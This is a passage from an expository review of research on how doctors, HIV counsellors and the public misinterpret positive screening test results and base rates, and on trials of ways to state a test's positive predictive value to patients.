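Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) adapted the scenarios for Istanbul in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. In Turkey, family physicians carry out much of the national screening for breast, cervical and bowel cancer. The researchers approached all 613 family physicians in five Istanbul districts and interviewed 414 face to face between November 2021 and March 2022. These doctors had an average of 17 years' experience, and most were general practitioners without specialist training.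 Each judged three people without symptoms who were due for cancer screening and three with symptoms of an infection.

The table gives the doctors' median estimates beside the range Ataç and colleagues took from guidelines and research. The last column gives the implied likelihood ratio for each pair of figures, which is the odds after a positive result divided by the odds before it.

| Test | Before the test: doctors (evidence) | After a positive: doctors (evidence) | Likelihood ratio: doctors (evidence) |
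|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram, breast cancer | 10% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (2.5–8.7%) | 9 (13–32) |
| Smear test, cervical cancer | 5% (0.01%) | 50% (0.14%) | 19 (14) |
| Stool test, bowel cancer | 5% (0.06%) | 40% (0.74%) | 13 (12) |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 20% (5%) | 85% (6.2%) | 23 (1.3) |
| Urine test, urinary infection | 40% (0–1%) | 90% (0–8.3%) | 14 (9) |
| PCR test, COVID-19 | 80% (45–56%) | 99% (95.4%) | 25 (16–25) |

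The doctors overestimated the probability of every disease, both before and after the test. Specialists came slightly closer than general practitioners in a few cases. For example, their median estimate of the probability of bowel cancer after a positive stool test was 25%, compared with 40% among general practitioners and an evidence-based figure of 0.74%.

### Two separate errors

A doctor's estimate after a positive test can be too high because the doctor overestimated the chance of disease beforehand or gave the result too much weight. Morgan and colleagues separated the two by calculating a likelihood ratio from each practitioner's estimates before and after the test. For the mammogram, the median was 44, while the evidence supports 13 to 33. For an exercise stress test, which looks for poor blood supply to the heart, it was 21, while the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. For a urine culture,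 it was 9, which matches the evidence.

In the mammogram scenario, practitioners overestimate the chance of cancer almost entirely because they think a healthy 45-year-old has a 1 in 20 chance of having it before the test. Correcting one error at a time in Bayes' rule shows this. A practitioner who starts at 5% and gives the mammogram the correct weight gets an answer between 41% and 63%, a range that includes the actual median answer of 50%. A practitioner who starts from the true figure of about 0.25% but exaggerates the mammogram's weight, with a likelihood ratio of 44, gets 10%, which is only slightly above the correct answer.

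The Istanbul figures suggest the same for cancer. The doctors adjusted their estimates by roughly the right factor after the three screening tests, but by too little after a positive mammogram. Their starting estimates were at least 30 times too high for breast cancer and 500 times too high for cervical cancer.

These doctors seem to have treated any positive result as fairly strong evidence. Across the six scenarios, their implied likelihood ratio stayed between 9 and 25, while the true value ran from 1.3 for the chest X-ray to about 30 for the mammogram, by the best estimate. Their approach happens to be about right for cancer screening, but it was badly wrong for the X-ray. The Americans varied more from test to test, but they made the same mistake with the stress test, which is weak evidence.

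Ataç and colleagues also included a control question that supplied the base rate and the test's accuracy. The median answer was 95%, and the correct answer was 2%. The doctors could not have overestimated the base rate here, because the question gave it to them. If a test has a false positive rate of 5%, like the one in Morgan's version, a positive result justifies an answer of 95% only if the patient had about a 49% chance of disease beforehand. So the same doctors overestimate the base rate when a survey leaves it out and fail to use it properly when a survey supplies it. A table of base rates would help them with the patients in the scenarios but not with the control question.

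Some of the numbers are less reliable than others. Few people say "0.2%" in conversation, so a doctor who means "very unlikely" may well say 5%. An answer of 50% can mean "I can't tell". Many of Morgan's respondents worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker. Ataç and colleagues note that Turkish family doctors usually have no up-to-date figures on how common the major diseases are.

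Some of the benchmarks are also doubtful. For COVID-19, Ataç and colleagues put the chance of infection after a negative test at 0.04%, while the doctors put it at 50%. If the starting probability was around half, the swab would have to miss fewer than 1 infected person in 1,000, which is hard to believe. The doctors were too pessimistic about a negative result, but probably by less than the comparison suggests. For pneumonia, Morgan's evidence gives a chance of 25 to 42% before the X-ray and the Istanbul evidence gives 5%, although one scenario derives from the other. These doubts don't justify an estimate of 50% for a woman with a positive smear, even if some doctors were thinking of the precancerous changes that smears mostly find.

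### When the base rate is a story

Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave eight written cases to surgeons who treat bones and joints. Each case had four possible answers, which the researchers had ranked by how closely they followed Bayes' rule. Of the 142 surgeons who answered at least one case, most were senior and three quarters taught trainees.

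In one case, a patient has hurt a wrist in a fall. From the examination, the surgeon puts the chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, at about 5%. A CT scan with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75% then shows a possible fracture, which raises the chance to about 15%. Of the surgeons, 11% chose this answer. Parisien and colleagues compared this result with an earlier survey of orthopaedic surgeons by Teunis and colleagues, in which 11% also answered correctly when the base rate mattered.

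That figure overstates how many surgeons neglected the base rate. The most popular answer, chosen by 54%, was that a positive scan raises the probability of a fracture without making it certain. This is true, and a surgeon who believed it would not treat the scan as proof. The remaining 35% said they would rely entirely or mostly on the scan, and this is a fairer estimate.

In the opposite case, the surgeon is 99% sure that bone in an open fracture has died, but a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity comes back negative. By Bayes' rule, there is still an 84% chance that the bone is dead. Only 28% of the surgeons called the probability high, half called it moderate, and the rest thought it low or unlikely. Neglecting the starting probability can make doctors alarmist, but when the disease is nearly certain it makes a negative result too reassuring.

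The surgeons did best on a case with no numbers in it. Identical twins have knee pain and identical scans, but one hurt the knee playing competitive football three days ago, and the other has a desk job and pain that has grown over months. Half of the surgeons chose the fully Bayesian answer, that the same scan means different things given the different histories, and only 1.5% said that the twins must have the same diagnosis. Parisien and colleagues caution that the case made the contrast unusually obvious. Still, the result suggests that clinicians readily use prior information when it comes as a patient's history but fail to use it when it comes as a percentage. If so, screening is a difficult case, because the prior information about a healthy woman is little more than a small number.

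Scores on one case did little to predict scores on another, and surgeons with more years in practice did no better than their juniors. Patrick Croskerry, who studies medical decisions, argues that experts rightly adapt their reasoning to the situation. Parisien and colleagues think this explains some of the variation and neglect of the base rate explains the rest, but their survey can't show how much each contributes.

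### What HIV counsellors tell a low-risk client

Doctors may tell a patient something different from what they write on a questionnaire. For *AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients* (1998), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert studied what counsellors tell clients. One of them visited 20 public health centres in Germany as a heterosexual man at low risk of HIV. At each one he had a counselling session, asked what a positive result would mean, and took an HIV test.

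At the time, about 0.01% of German heterosexual men outside the known risk groups had HIV. The laboratories ran several tests on each blood sample, and together these had a false positive rate of roughly 0.01%. Of 10,000 such men, about one had the virus and would almost certainly test positive, and about one of the other 9,999 would also test positive, so a low-risk man with a positive result had about a 50% chance of being infected.

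Half of the counsellors told the client that a positive result would make it 100% certain he had the virus. Most said that false positives do not occur. Even if they meant the confirmed result, they were wrong, because the 50% chance of infection already takes the repeat tests into account. These errors are serious because a positive HIV result can lead to mental disorders and even suicide, according to evidence cited by Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018) in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*.

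Gigerenzer and his co-authors sent their findings to every counselling centre in Germany. Sixteen years after the first study, Prinz and colleagues repeated it at 32 randomly selected centres. The advice on whether a positive result means certain infection had not improved. Of 30 counsellors, 18 conveyed that it does, compared with 10 of 20 in 1998, though with groups this small the increase could easily be chance. Sixteen of the 30 presented the test as never giving a false positive, and 15 as never missing an infection. One counsellor stated the PPV correctly.

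*Communicating HIV Results to Low-Risk Individuals* (Ellis and Brase, 2015) reports on interviews with 29 American counsellors at state and national HIV hotlines. None gave an accurate figure for a low-risk woman's chance of infection after a positive test, but they were more likely than the German counsellors in the 1998 study to say that false positives happen. A client who hears this at least has reason to wait for further testing. It is unclear whether the difference between the two groups reflects the passage of time, the country, or the use of telephone interviews rather than undercover visits.

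In the 1998 undercover study, the same man, or at least the same type of client, asked the questions each time, so it doesn't show how counsellors speak to someone more frightened or less well informed. The counselling also took place before the test, when a counsellor who expected a negative result may have seen certainty as a harmless simplification. Even so, the study is the strongest evidence about what professionals say, because they didn't know they were being studied. Ataç and colleagues concede that their face-to-face interviews may have changed how the doctors answered.

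### Have clinicians improved?

Answers to the 1978 question show no sign of improvement. The three small studies found 18%, 23% and 17% correct, but they could have missed a modest change. With 60 people in each, the first and last results are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 12. All three studies recruited whoever was available at particular hospitals, and the last was in a different country. The larger surveys make a big improvement unlikely. If at least three quarters of Morgan's 553 practitioners answered 95% or more, at most a quarter were right.

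Most of Eddy's physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70 to 80%, while the median answer in both the Baltimore-led and Istanbul surveys forty years later was 50%. The lower figure may not reflect progress. Eddy gave his physicians a sensitivity of about 80%, which they could repeat as their answer, whereas the later surveys gave no figures. That difference alone could account for the drop.

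The most favourable result comes from a 2014 survey of American obstetricians and gynaecologists, 49% of whom could calculate the PPV of a screening mammogram. These doctors deal with mammography constantly and were asked different questions from those in Casscells's study, so the difference between their 49% and Casscells's 18% could reflect specialty or wording as well as date. Showing a trend would require asking comparable random samples of doctors the same questions at intervals, which nobody in this literature has done.

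Doctors' estimates after a positive test were closest to the evidence in the COVID-19 scenario, where they estimated 99% and the evidence supported 95%. Ataç and colleagues find this hopeful and credit the health ministry's regularly updated guidance. The guidance may have helped, but with a true figure of 95%, doctors could not have overestimated by more than five percentage points. Treating every positive as near-certain gives the right answer whenever the disease is common, as it is during a winter wave of infections.

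### Does the wrong number matter?

Many doctors would not be troubled by these findings. One respondent in Morgan and colleagues' study said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". Morgan and colleagues cite an earlier study of general practice in which doctors first recognised a pattern, and only 10% went on to reason about probabilities. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow calls the woman back for more images and perhaps a biopsy, whether her doctor thinks her chance of cancer is 8% or 50%. A wrong estimate affects her care only if the right course of action at 8% differs from the right one at 50%.

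This is a good defence of screening programmes with fixed rules for follow-up, and of some treatment decisions. The practitioners in Morgan's study gave a median chance of pneumonia of 95% after a positive X-ray, though the evidence supports 46 to 65%, and 99.6% of them would prescribe antibiotics. At 46% a doctor would probably prescribe them anyway, so the error does the patient no harm.

The defence fails when a doctor treats a patient because of the first result. In Morgan's survey, 78% of practitioners would treat a woman for poor blood supply to the heart after a positive stress test, although her chance of having the condition was 2 to 11%. After a positive urine culture, 71% would give antibiotics to a 65-year-old man who had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty in passing it. His chance of an infection that needed treatment was 8% at most. Ataç and colleagues point out that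 such prescribing contributes to antibiotic resistance. The practitioners were saying what they would do for invented patients, and they may be more or less careful with real ones.

Parisien and colleagues estimated the harm in the scaphoid case. Of 100 patients with a 5% chance of fracture, about 28 would have a positive scan, and about 24 of those would have no fracture. The 35% of surgeons who deferred to the scan would expose most patients with positive scans to unnecessary casts, scans and worry. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the risk that an untreated scaphoid fracture won't heal. A surgeon who fully understood that the chance of fracture after a positive scan was 15% might still splint the wrist and look again in two weeks.

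Doctors can also misread the follow-up tests meant to correct an earlier mistake, so these tests are less of a safeguard than they seem. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a pathologist who has examined a tissue sample and is 99% sure that the patient has tumour A, with a 1% chance of tumour B, which needs different treatment. A stain that is positive in 80% of B tumours and 10% of A tumours then comes out positive. The chance of tumour B is only about 7%, but a pathologist who takes the stain at face value would change the diagnosis, and the patient would get the wrong treatment.

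The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) adds that a doctor who accepts a false positive as the explanation for a patient's symptoms may stop looking for the real cause. It calls this a likely consequence of overestimation, but the surveys don't show whether it happens, because they recorded only what clinicians think and say they would do, and none followed patients afterwards.

A woman with a positive mammogram may wait days or weeks for a biopsy, and no follow-up rule corrects what her doctor tells her in the meantime. If she asks how likely it is that she has cancer, the typical answer in both Istanbul and the United States would be 50%, although the evidence supports a figure below 10%.

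## What the public expects of screening tests

Patients have expectations of what a test can tell them before any doctor explains a result. In surveys of people who are not waiting for a test result, nearly everyone knows that screening tests can be wrong, but most don't know how often a positive result is false, and most want to be screened anyway.

### What people think an abnormal finding means

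In 2014 the Health Information National Trends Survey, a US government survey of 3,677 adults, included four true-or-false statements about screening tests such as mammograms, smear tests and colonoscopies. The National Cancer Institute's *How Americans View the Accuracy and Value of Cancer Screening Tests* gives the results:

| Statement | Correct answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The tests can definitely tell that a person has cancer | False | 71.5% |
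| After an abnormal finding, a person needs more tests to know if it is cancer | True | 91.6% |
| An abnormal finding is very likely to be cancer | False | 34.5% |
| The harms of the tests sometimes outweigh the benefits | True | 19.7% |

Only 5.6% got all four right. While 91.6% of respondents knew that an abnormal finding calls for more tests, only 34.5% rejected the idea that it is very likely to be cancer. At least 57% therefore knew that more tests were needed but did not reject the idea that cancer was very likely. Someone who believes both may see the next test as a formality that will confirm the cancer. If so, knowing about confirmatory tests does little to make the wait less frightening.

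"Very likely" is vague, and some people may have called the statement true because they took it to mean "likely enough to worry about". Hamm and Smith (1998), in *The Accuracy of Patients' Judgments of Disease Probability*, avoided this problem by asking for numbers. In the waiting rooms of two American clinics, 184 patients read about a person like themselves whose symptoms suggested one of six conditions. Given no statistics, they estimated how many of 100 such people have the condition, how often the test is right, and how many of 100 people with a positive result have the condition.

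The table compares their average answers with figures that Hamm and Smith calculated with Bayes' rule from published data on each test and three physicians' estimates of the base rate.

| Condition and test | Chance of disease after a positive: calculated | Patients' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Slipped disc, CT scan | 12% | 80% |
| Blood clot in the lung, blood oxygen | 21% | 78% |
| Blocked bowel, X-ray | 45% | 80% |
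| Heart attack, ECG | 88% | 79% |
| HIV, blood test | 90% | 73% |
| Strep throat, throat culture | 92% | 79% |

The calculated figures range from 12% to 92%, while the patients' averages all fall between 73% and 80%. The patients seem to have applied one general idea of what a positive test means to every disease, which made them far too alarmed about the CT scan and not alarmed enough about the HIV test. Personal experience of a condition barely improved their answers. Their median answer was 95%, which is also the most common answer doctors give to the 1978 question, although the patients had no false positive rate to subtract from 100%.

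The patients allowed for error, estimating on average that a test finds 73% of people with the disease and correctly clears 73% of people without it. But they gave the people in the stories, who had symptoms, an average 41% chance of disease before the test. If people interpret a positive screening test the same way, their answers will be even further from the truth, because hardly anyone screened has the disease.

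### How much people want screening

In 2004 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and two colleagues published a survey of 500 American adults, 87% of whom thought routine cancer screening was almost always a good idea. Of the 500, 38% had had a false positive. More than 40% of those people called the experience very scary or the scariest time of their lives, yet 98% were glad they had been screened.

Jo Waller and colleagues put several of the same questions to people in Britain in 2012, and nearly 90% thought that screening was almost always a good idea, according to *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in Great Britain*. In December 2024 Dannhauser, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, asked the questions again. Of 603 adults in the UK, 93% agreed. The researchers also compared people aged 50 to 80 in the two British surveys:

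| Belief | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of cancers that grow too slowly to cause problems | 48% | 64% |
| Would want a test for such a cancer | 50% | 85% |
| Would want a test for a cancer that nobody can treat | 55% | 77% |
| Has had too few screening tests | 27% | 47% |
| Thinks it irresponsible not to go for screening | 64% | 39% |

*Overdiagnosis* means finding a real cancer that would never have caused harm, whereas in a false alarm there is no cancer. Between 2012 and 2024 more people heard of slow-growing cancers, and the share who wanted a test for them rose, although many experts assume that people who understood overdiagnosis would be less keen on screening. Cancer Research UK's *Cancer screening the difference between what people say and what they do* (2015) suggests two explanations. People may not realise that overdiagnosis can lead to unnecessary surgery, chemotherapy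 or radiotherapy. Or they may see cancer so firmly as a killer that they would want any tumour removed, even with no clear benefit to their health.

The 35-point rise between 2012 and 2024 is so large that differences between the samples probably explain part of it. The 2024 respondents were paid volunteers from an online research panel. They were better educated than the 2012 sample, and 53% had a degree. Dannhauser and colleagues also point out that people interested in screening are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

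Few surveys include direct questions about false alarms. Dannhauser and colleagues cite a British survey from 2019 in which 80% of respondents wanted doctors to diagnose cancer as early as possible even if this raised false alarms. The question did not specify how many false alarms there would be. In May 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,000 Americans about blood tests that look for many cancers at once, and 67% said they would be somewhat or very likely to take one (*What stands between people and cancer screening*, 2026). In the English trial of Galleri, a test of this kind, almost half of the positive results were false. Interest in the tests is weak evidence of how people would feel about that figure.

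### Do countries differ?

Americans in 2004 and Britons in 2012 were almost equally enthusiastic about screening, although only Britain has a national programme that invites people to be screened. People also tend to overestimate what screening achieves. *Public knowledge of benefits of breast and prostate cancer screening in Europe* (2009) is based on interviews with 10,228 people in nine countries. Ninety-two percent of women overestimated how many deaths mammography prevents by a factor of at least ten or said they didn't know. For men and the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, the figure was 89%. Women aged 50 to 69, whom screening programmes invite, were not much better informed than other women.

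Knowledge of harms varies more. For *Factors affecting intention to screen after being informed of benefits and harms*, Ritchie, Van Hal and Van den Broucke (2022) surveyed 1,180 women aged 50 and over in five countries. The women first said whether they thought mammography had benefits and risks, had only benefits, or served to prevent cancer. They then read that screening has both benefits and harms and said whether this made them more or less likely to attend. The researchers also measured *health literacy* by asking the women how difficult it was for them to find, understand and use health information.

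| Country | Knew of benefits and harms | Sufficient health literacy | More likely to attend after reading about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Belgium | 24% | 17% | 41% |
| France | 21% | 24% | 51% |
| Spain | 14% | 20% | 90% |
| Italy | 13% | 19% | 64% |

With about 235 women per country, the gap between Britain and Belgium could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Italy or Spain probably isn't. *Organized Breast and Cervical Cancer Screening* cites a European survey in which Italian women also came last, with 13.3%.

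Official information is one possible reason. In *Online information about risks and benefits of screening mammography* (2018), Spagnoli, Navaro and colleagues compared the first ten websites for the public that came up in an internet search on mammography in each of ten European countries. British sites gave the most information, with 39 of a possible 70 items. From 2013 the National Health Service also gave people more detail about the benefits and harms of screening, including figures on overdiagnosis. British women's first place in the table fits this explanation, but their lead is narrow, and three quarters of them still didn't know that mammography has harms.

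In the nine-country survey, people who often consulted doctors or health pamphlets overestimated the benefits slightly more than others. The correlations were 0.07 and 0.06, so use of either source accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's estimates. People who are keen on screening may simply read more pamphlets, so this doesn't prove that pamphlets mislead. But it does suggest that readers learned very little about the size of the benefit from the pamphlets of the time. Russian women gave the most realistic estimates, possibly because Russia had fewer pamphlets promoting mammography. The survey can't confirm this, because Russia differs from the other eight countries in many other ways.

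Schooling makes some difference within a country. In the American survey of 2014, people with less education gave less accurate answers, and in the British survey of 2024, people who had stayed at school to 18 were more likely to have heard of slow-growing cancers than people who had left at 16. But schooling doesn't clearly explain the differences between countries. Belgian women were the least likely to have sufficient health literacy but the second most likely to know about harms. The health literacy questionnaire also doesn't measure numeracy, since it records how easy people find health information and includes no calculations. Numeracy may matter more for estimating how many deaths screening prevents, which requires understanding small proportions, than for knowing that screening has harms. Testing this would take a survey that measures numeracy and beliefs about screening in the same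 people in several countries.

The data are weakest on culture. In the five countries, 64% of the women said that the people who mattered to them thought they should have breast screening. Women's sense of what others expected helped predict whether they intended to go, while their health literacy had little effect. This shows that social expectations influence attendance, but not that they explain why Italian women know less about harms than British women. The countries also differ in their schools, leaflets and attitudes to medicine, and a comparison of five countries can't separate the effects of these differences.

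Some official surveys of what the public knows about screening have left out false alarms. *Health information provision, health knowledge and health behaviours* scores women's knowledge of breast cancer from 0 to 6, based on their responses to six statements in a European Union survey, the Eurobarometer. One statement is that a mammogram will detect signs of breast cancer, and a woman scores a point by calling it true. None of the six mentions false alarms, so a woman could get full marks without having heard of them.

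### How many false alarms is a life worth?

In 1997 Schwartz, Woloshin and three colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 800 randomly chosen American women. *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (2000) reports the answers of 479 women who had never had breast cancer. Of these women, 99% knew that ten years of annual mammograms can produce a false positive. Their median estimate of a woman's chance of getting one was 20%. Research at the time put the chance at 47% for a false positive that led to any follow-up and 19% for one that led to a biopsy.

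The women also said how many false positives they would accept for each life saved. Sixty-three percent would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the real number at 30 to 200, assuming that of every 1,000 women screened for about ten years, 200 to 400 would have a false positive and 2 to 6 would avoid dying of breast cancer.

These answers may reflect an informed choice, in which women know that false alarms happen and accept the worry in return for safety. Schwartz and colleagues favour this reading. Not knowing what a false positive is like does not seem to explain the women's tolerance, because many who had been through one were tolerant too. Of the 76 women who had had a biopsy that found no cancer, 71% would accept 500 or more false positives per life saved, and 39% would accept 10,000 or more. And 93% of them said that mammography could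 not harm a woman without breast cancer, which suggests that they did not count their own false alarms as harm.

In the 2004 survey, 98% of people who had had a false positive said they were glad they had been screened. This seems to point the same way, but it is weaker evidence, because someone who has feared cancer for weeks will naturally be relieved to learn that she doesn't have it, even though the false alarm caused the fear. People who felt differently might say so in an interview or stay away from later screening, but a question about whether they were glad is unlikely to reveal it.

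People may instead accept false alarms because they don't see the harms or because they overestimate the benefits. In the 2000 survey, 92% of the women said that mammography could not harm a woman without breast cancer. Of the 30 who explained what harm they had in mind, 16 mentioned radiation and only 3 mentioned false positives. Ritchie and colleagues found that only 19.5% of European women knew that screening has harms as well as benefits. A similar share of Americans in 2014, 19.7%, knew that the harms sometimes outweigh the benefits.

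The 2000 survey also measured whether women knew that false alarms happen, not whether they knew that most alarms are false. The 2014 survey came closer to measuring the second, and nearly two thirds of its respondents answered incorrectly.

Schwartz and colleagues found no evidence that women tolerated false positives because they expected too much of mammography. The most common answer was that screening halves a woman's risk of dying of breast cancer, and the next most common was that it cuts the risk by a third, which the researchers then considered correct. But these are relative reductions, so the number of lives saved depends on the initial risk. Cutting a risk of 6 in 1,000 by a third saves 2 lives per 1,000 women, while cutting a risk of 150 in 1,000 by a third saves 50. Nobody can overestimate a one-third reduction tenfold, because a reduction can't exceed 100%, so the errors in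 the nine-country survey must concern the number of lives saved. A woman could give the answer considered correct in 1997 and still think that screening saves many times more lives than it does.

The figure of 10,000 is hard to take as a considered judgement. If 20% to 40% of women have a false positive in ten years, a programme that produced 10,000 false positives for each life saved would have to screen 25,000 to 50,000 women to save one life. That would make it at least 50 times less effective than the researchers thought mammography was. Many of the women were probably expressing the value that a life is worth any number of scares, rather than estimating how many would be acceptable.

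A European experiment asked 1,018 women to choose between descriptions of invented screening programmes. According to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, over 60% were prepared to accept a 20% false positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. In a group of 1,000 women, that is about 200 false alarms for 30 cancers, or roughly 7 for each cancer found, compared with about 12 in the mammography problem. Most were therefore willing to accept a false alarm rate twice as high as in that problem, but for a test that found nearly four times as many cancers.

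### Wanting a test that saves no lives

Many people want a screening test even when it won't help them live longer, which suggests that a longer life is not their only reason for accepting false alarms. Laura Scherer, a psychologist then at the University of Missouri, and her colleagues asked 1,601 Americans aged 40 to 70 about a test for breast or prostate cancer that "unquestionably" did not extend life or reduce the chance of dying of cancer. Forty-three percent wanted it, according to the first results, which appeared among the conference papers in *2D Oral Abstracts* (2016).

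The researchers varied how they described the test's harms. Of the people who read only that the test could lead to "unnecessary treatment", 51% wanted the test. Of those who read a detailed list that included anxiety, debt, infection, hospital stays and death, 34% did. Because chance decided who read which version, the difference is good evidence that some enthusiasm for the test depends on not seeing its harms spelled out.

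Only 54% of participants accepted the statement that the test saved no lives. A third of these, about 18% of the whole sample, still wanted it, so most of the 43% who wanted the test had not accepted that it was useless. The published paper, *A bias for action in cancer screening* (2018), adds a second study and reports that over half of participants wanted the test. It found that worry about cancer and a wish for reassurance and health information all helped to explain why, even after the researchers allowed for people's beliefs about benefits and risks.

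These results complicate the idea that people accept worry in exchange for safety. Some people seem to want the test because they are already worried and hope the result will reassure them. Scherer told Medical Xpress for *Patients prefer to have cancer screenings despite risks and warnings* (2018) that people want to do something about the threat of cancer, and would rather have a useless test than none. A false alarm harms people who want reassurance because it brings the worry they hoped to relieve.

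Researchers disagree about how much information changes people's minds about screening. In another of Scherer's studies, 77% of 1,208 men aged 40 and over wanted a PSA test after reading basic information about it. That fell to 56% after they saw pictures showing how many lives the test saves and how often it leads to false positives and overdiagnosis. Nathan Hodson, of the Harvard School of Public Health, concluded from his own experiment that people are largely unresponsive to data about screening. He thinks the most likely reason is accessibility bias, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. Scherer's results partly fit his conclusion, since more than half of the men still wanted the test after seeing the data.

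People may also hear about harms and discount them. In *Defining the information needs of lung cancer screening participants*, some people considering screening said that the harms were "so rare" or that "nothing is 100%". *Perspectives of international experts and the Danish citizens on the 'relevant knowledge'* reports on focus groups with 54 Danish citizens and nine international experts. The experts thought people deciding about screening should know about its harms, but only a minority of the citizens considered this important. The citizens did want numbers on the possible outcomes of screening, and a false alarm is one of the most common.

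## Trials of ways to explain a result to patients

Leaflets about medical tests seldom give the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a person with a positive result has the condition. They give the base rate, sensitivity and false positive rate, which most people can't combine to work out the PPV. In *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, Navarrete, Correia and colleagues (2015) argue that health services should instead give patients the PPV for the group they belong to.

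One example is a Canadian brochure for Harmony, a blood test in pregnancy that looks for three disorders caused by an extra chromosome. The brochure gave the test a detection rate of up to 99% and a false positive rate as low as 0.1% for all three. At those rates, the PPV is 55% for trisomy 21 (Down syndrome), which affects about 1 birth in 800, 14% for trisomy 18 (1 in 6,000), and 6% for trisomy 13 (1 in 16,000). Parents who read the brochure had every number they needed to work this out, but they probably didn't realize that a positive result for trisomy 13 would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

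Navarrete and colleagues proposed this and asked other researchers to test it. Several teams have run relevant trials, which gave people the same result explained in different ways. Nearly all the trials asked people to imagine the result. Some measured whether people understood it, and others measured how worried it made them or what they intended to do next. An explanation that improved one of these often left the others unchanged.

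### Stating the PPV directly

The closest test of the proposal is a Munich study, *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* (Brose, Binder and colleagues, 2023). In it, 109 adults watched four videos of a doctor explaining a test to a patient, each about a different disease. In one version of the thyroid cancer video, the doctor said that 50 of 1,000 patients have the cancer, and that 20 of those 50 and 110 of the other 950 have a suspicious ultrasound scan. A listener has to add 20 and 110 to learn that 20 of 130 patients with a suspicious scan have cancer. In the other version, the doctor said that 130 of 1,000 patients have a suspicious scan and that 20 of those 130 have cancer. Both versions used counts, so only the order of the information differed.

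Half of the videos in each version came with a "frequency net", a diagram that shows all the counts at once, including the 20 and the 130. Participants knew the question beforehand and had to fill in both numbers correctly after watching once.

| The doctor's figures | Diagram | Correct on the first video | Correct across all four videos | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results among the sick and the healthy | No | 7% | 10% | 106 seconds |
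| Test results among the sick and the healthy | Yes | 15% | 37% | 13.5 seconds |
| Disease among those who test positive | No | 57% | 72% | 14.5 seconds |
| Disease among those who test positive | Yes | 30% | 61% | 14 seconds |

Giving the PPV directly raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 72%. The gain was this large partly because people had to remember the answer instead of calculating it. The comparison is still fair, because a doctor who states the PPV spares the patient that calculation. The difference in speed is less reliable, because only 11 people answered correctly in the slowest condition.

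Surprisingly, more than a quarter of the participants could not repeat two numbers they had been told to listen for, and on the first video 43% could not. The participants' average age was 29, 39% had a university degree, and 19% worked in medicine or studied it. A frightened patient who doesn't know which number matters would probably do worse, though she could ask the doctor to repeat it. Participants who watched the videos a second time improved.

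The diagram helped when the doctor had not stated the PPV, but when the doctor had, people did worse with the diagram than without it. Brose and colleagues suspect that the extra counts confused people, but they did not measure mental effort, and the drop on the first video (from 57% to 30%) comes from groups of about 27 people. Still, a letter that states the PPV probably gains little from a diagram of the other counts.

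Brose and colleagues recorded accuracy and speed but didn't ask whether participants were satisfied with the explanation or believed it. Someone who writes "20 out of 130" has repeated what the doctor said, and may still think her own chances are worse.

### When nobody knows the patient's base rate

A serious objection to stating an exact PPV is that the base rate for a patient's group may be unknown or may not fit her. Navarrete and colleagues report that a common prenatal screening procedure has a PPV of 2% for 20-year-old mothers, among whom about 1 fetus in 1,000 has the chromosome disorder, and 34% for 42-year-olds, among whom 1 in 38 does. A clinic that quoted one average figure to both women would mislead both. Navarrete and colleagues propose publishing a PPV for each risk group and helping people find their own by age, family history or behaviour. This suits pregnancy, where figures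 by age exist, but it suits an epidemic much less well, because the base rate can change within weeks.

In *Information given by websites selling home self-sampling COVID-19 tests*, Taylor-Phillips, Berhane and colleagues (2020) examined 27 websites that were selling 41 tests in May 2020. The sites gave a sensitivity or specificity for 27 of the tests but a PPV for only 5, although the researchers regard predictive values as the most important accuracy figures for a buyer. They argue that sellers can reasonably calculate these values from an informed estimate of how common the infection is.

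No website explained accuracy fully, so the researchers wrote a model text, which says that 92 of 100 people who test positive have COVID-19. That figure assumes that 100 of every 1,000 people tested are infected. If only 10 are, the PPV is 55%, and if only 1 is, it is 11%. The model text states its assumption only further down, under "more detail on the science". Readers who stop after the main message could be badly misled in months when infection is less common.

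The objection is sound against a single figure that doesn't say whom it describes, but it is a poor argument for going back to sensitivity and specificity. A patient who gets only those still has to start from some base rate, and her guess is unlikely to be better than those of the doctors surveyed, who greatly overestimated it. An honest message can say "of women your age who come for routine screening", or give a range for people with and without symptoms. This may be hard to fit into a letter, but a patient given only sensitivity and specificity faces the same uncertainty without being told about it.

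The objection is weakest for organised screening. A programme that follows up the people it recalls can calculate the PPV as the share of them who turned out to have the disease, without having to guess the base rate.

### Official wordings of COVID-19 results

Health authorities more often warn people that a test can be wrong than tell them how often it is wrong. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a comparison of the two approaches, because countries described the same kind of test very differently. In September 2020 Britain's National Health Service stated on its website, "A positive result means you had coronavirus when the test was done." New Zealand's Ministry of Health gave a long account of laboratory accuracy and added that tests "don't work as well in the real world". The American text fell between these two.

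Recchia, Schneider and Freeman, in *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, tested these texts on 1,744 people in Britain that autumn. Everyone read about John, who felt ill and had a 50% chance of having the virus, according to a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read that John's test was positive or negative, and then to read the British, American or New Zealand text, a British text with added warnings, or no further text. Based on the researchers' accuracy figures, John's chance of having the virus was about 93% after a positive result and about 24% after a negative one.

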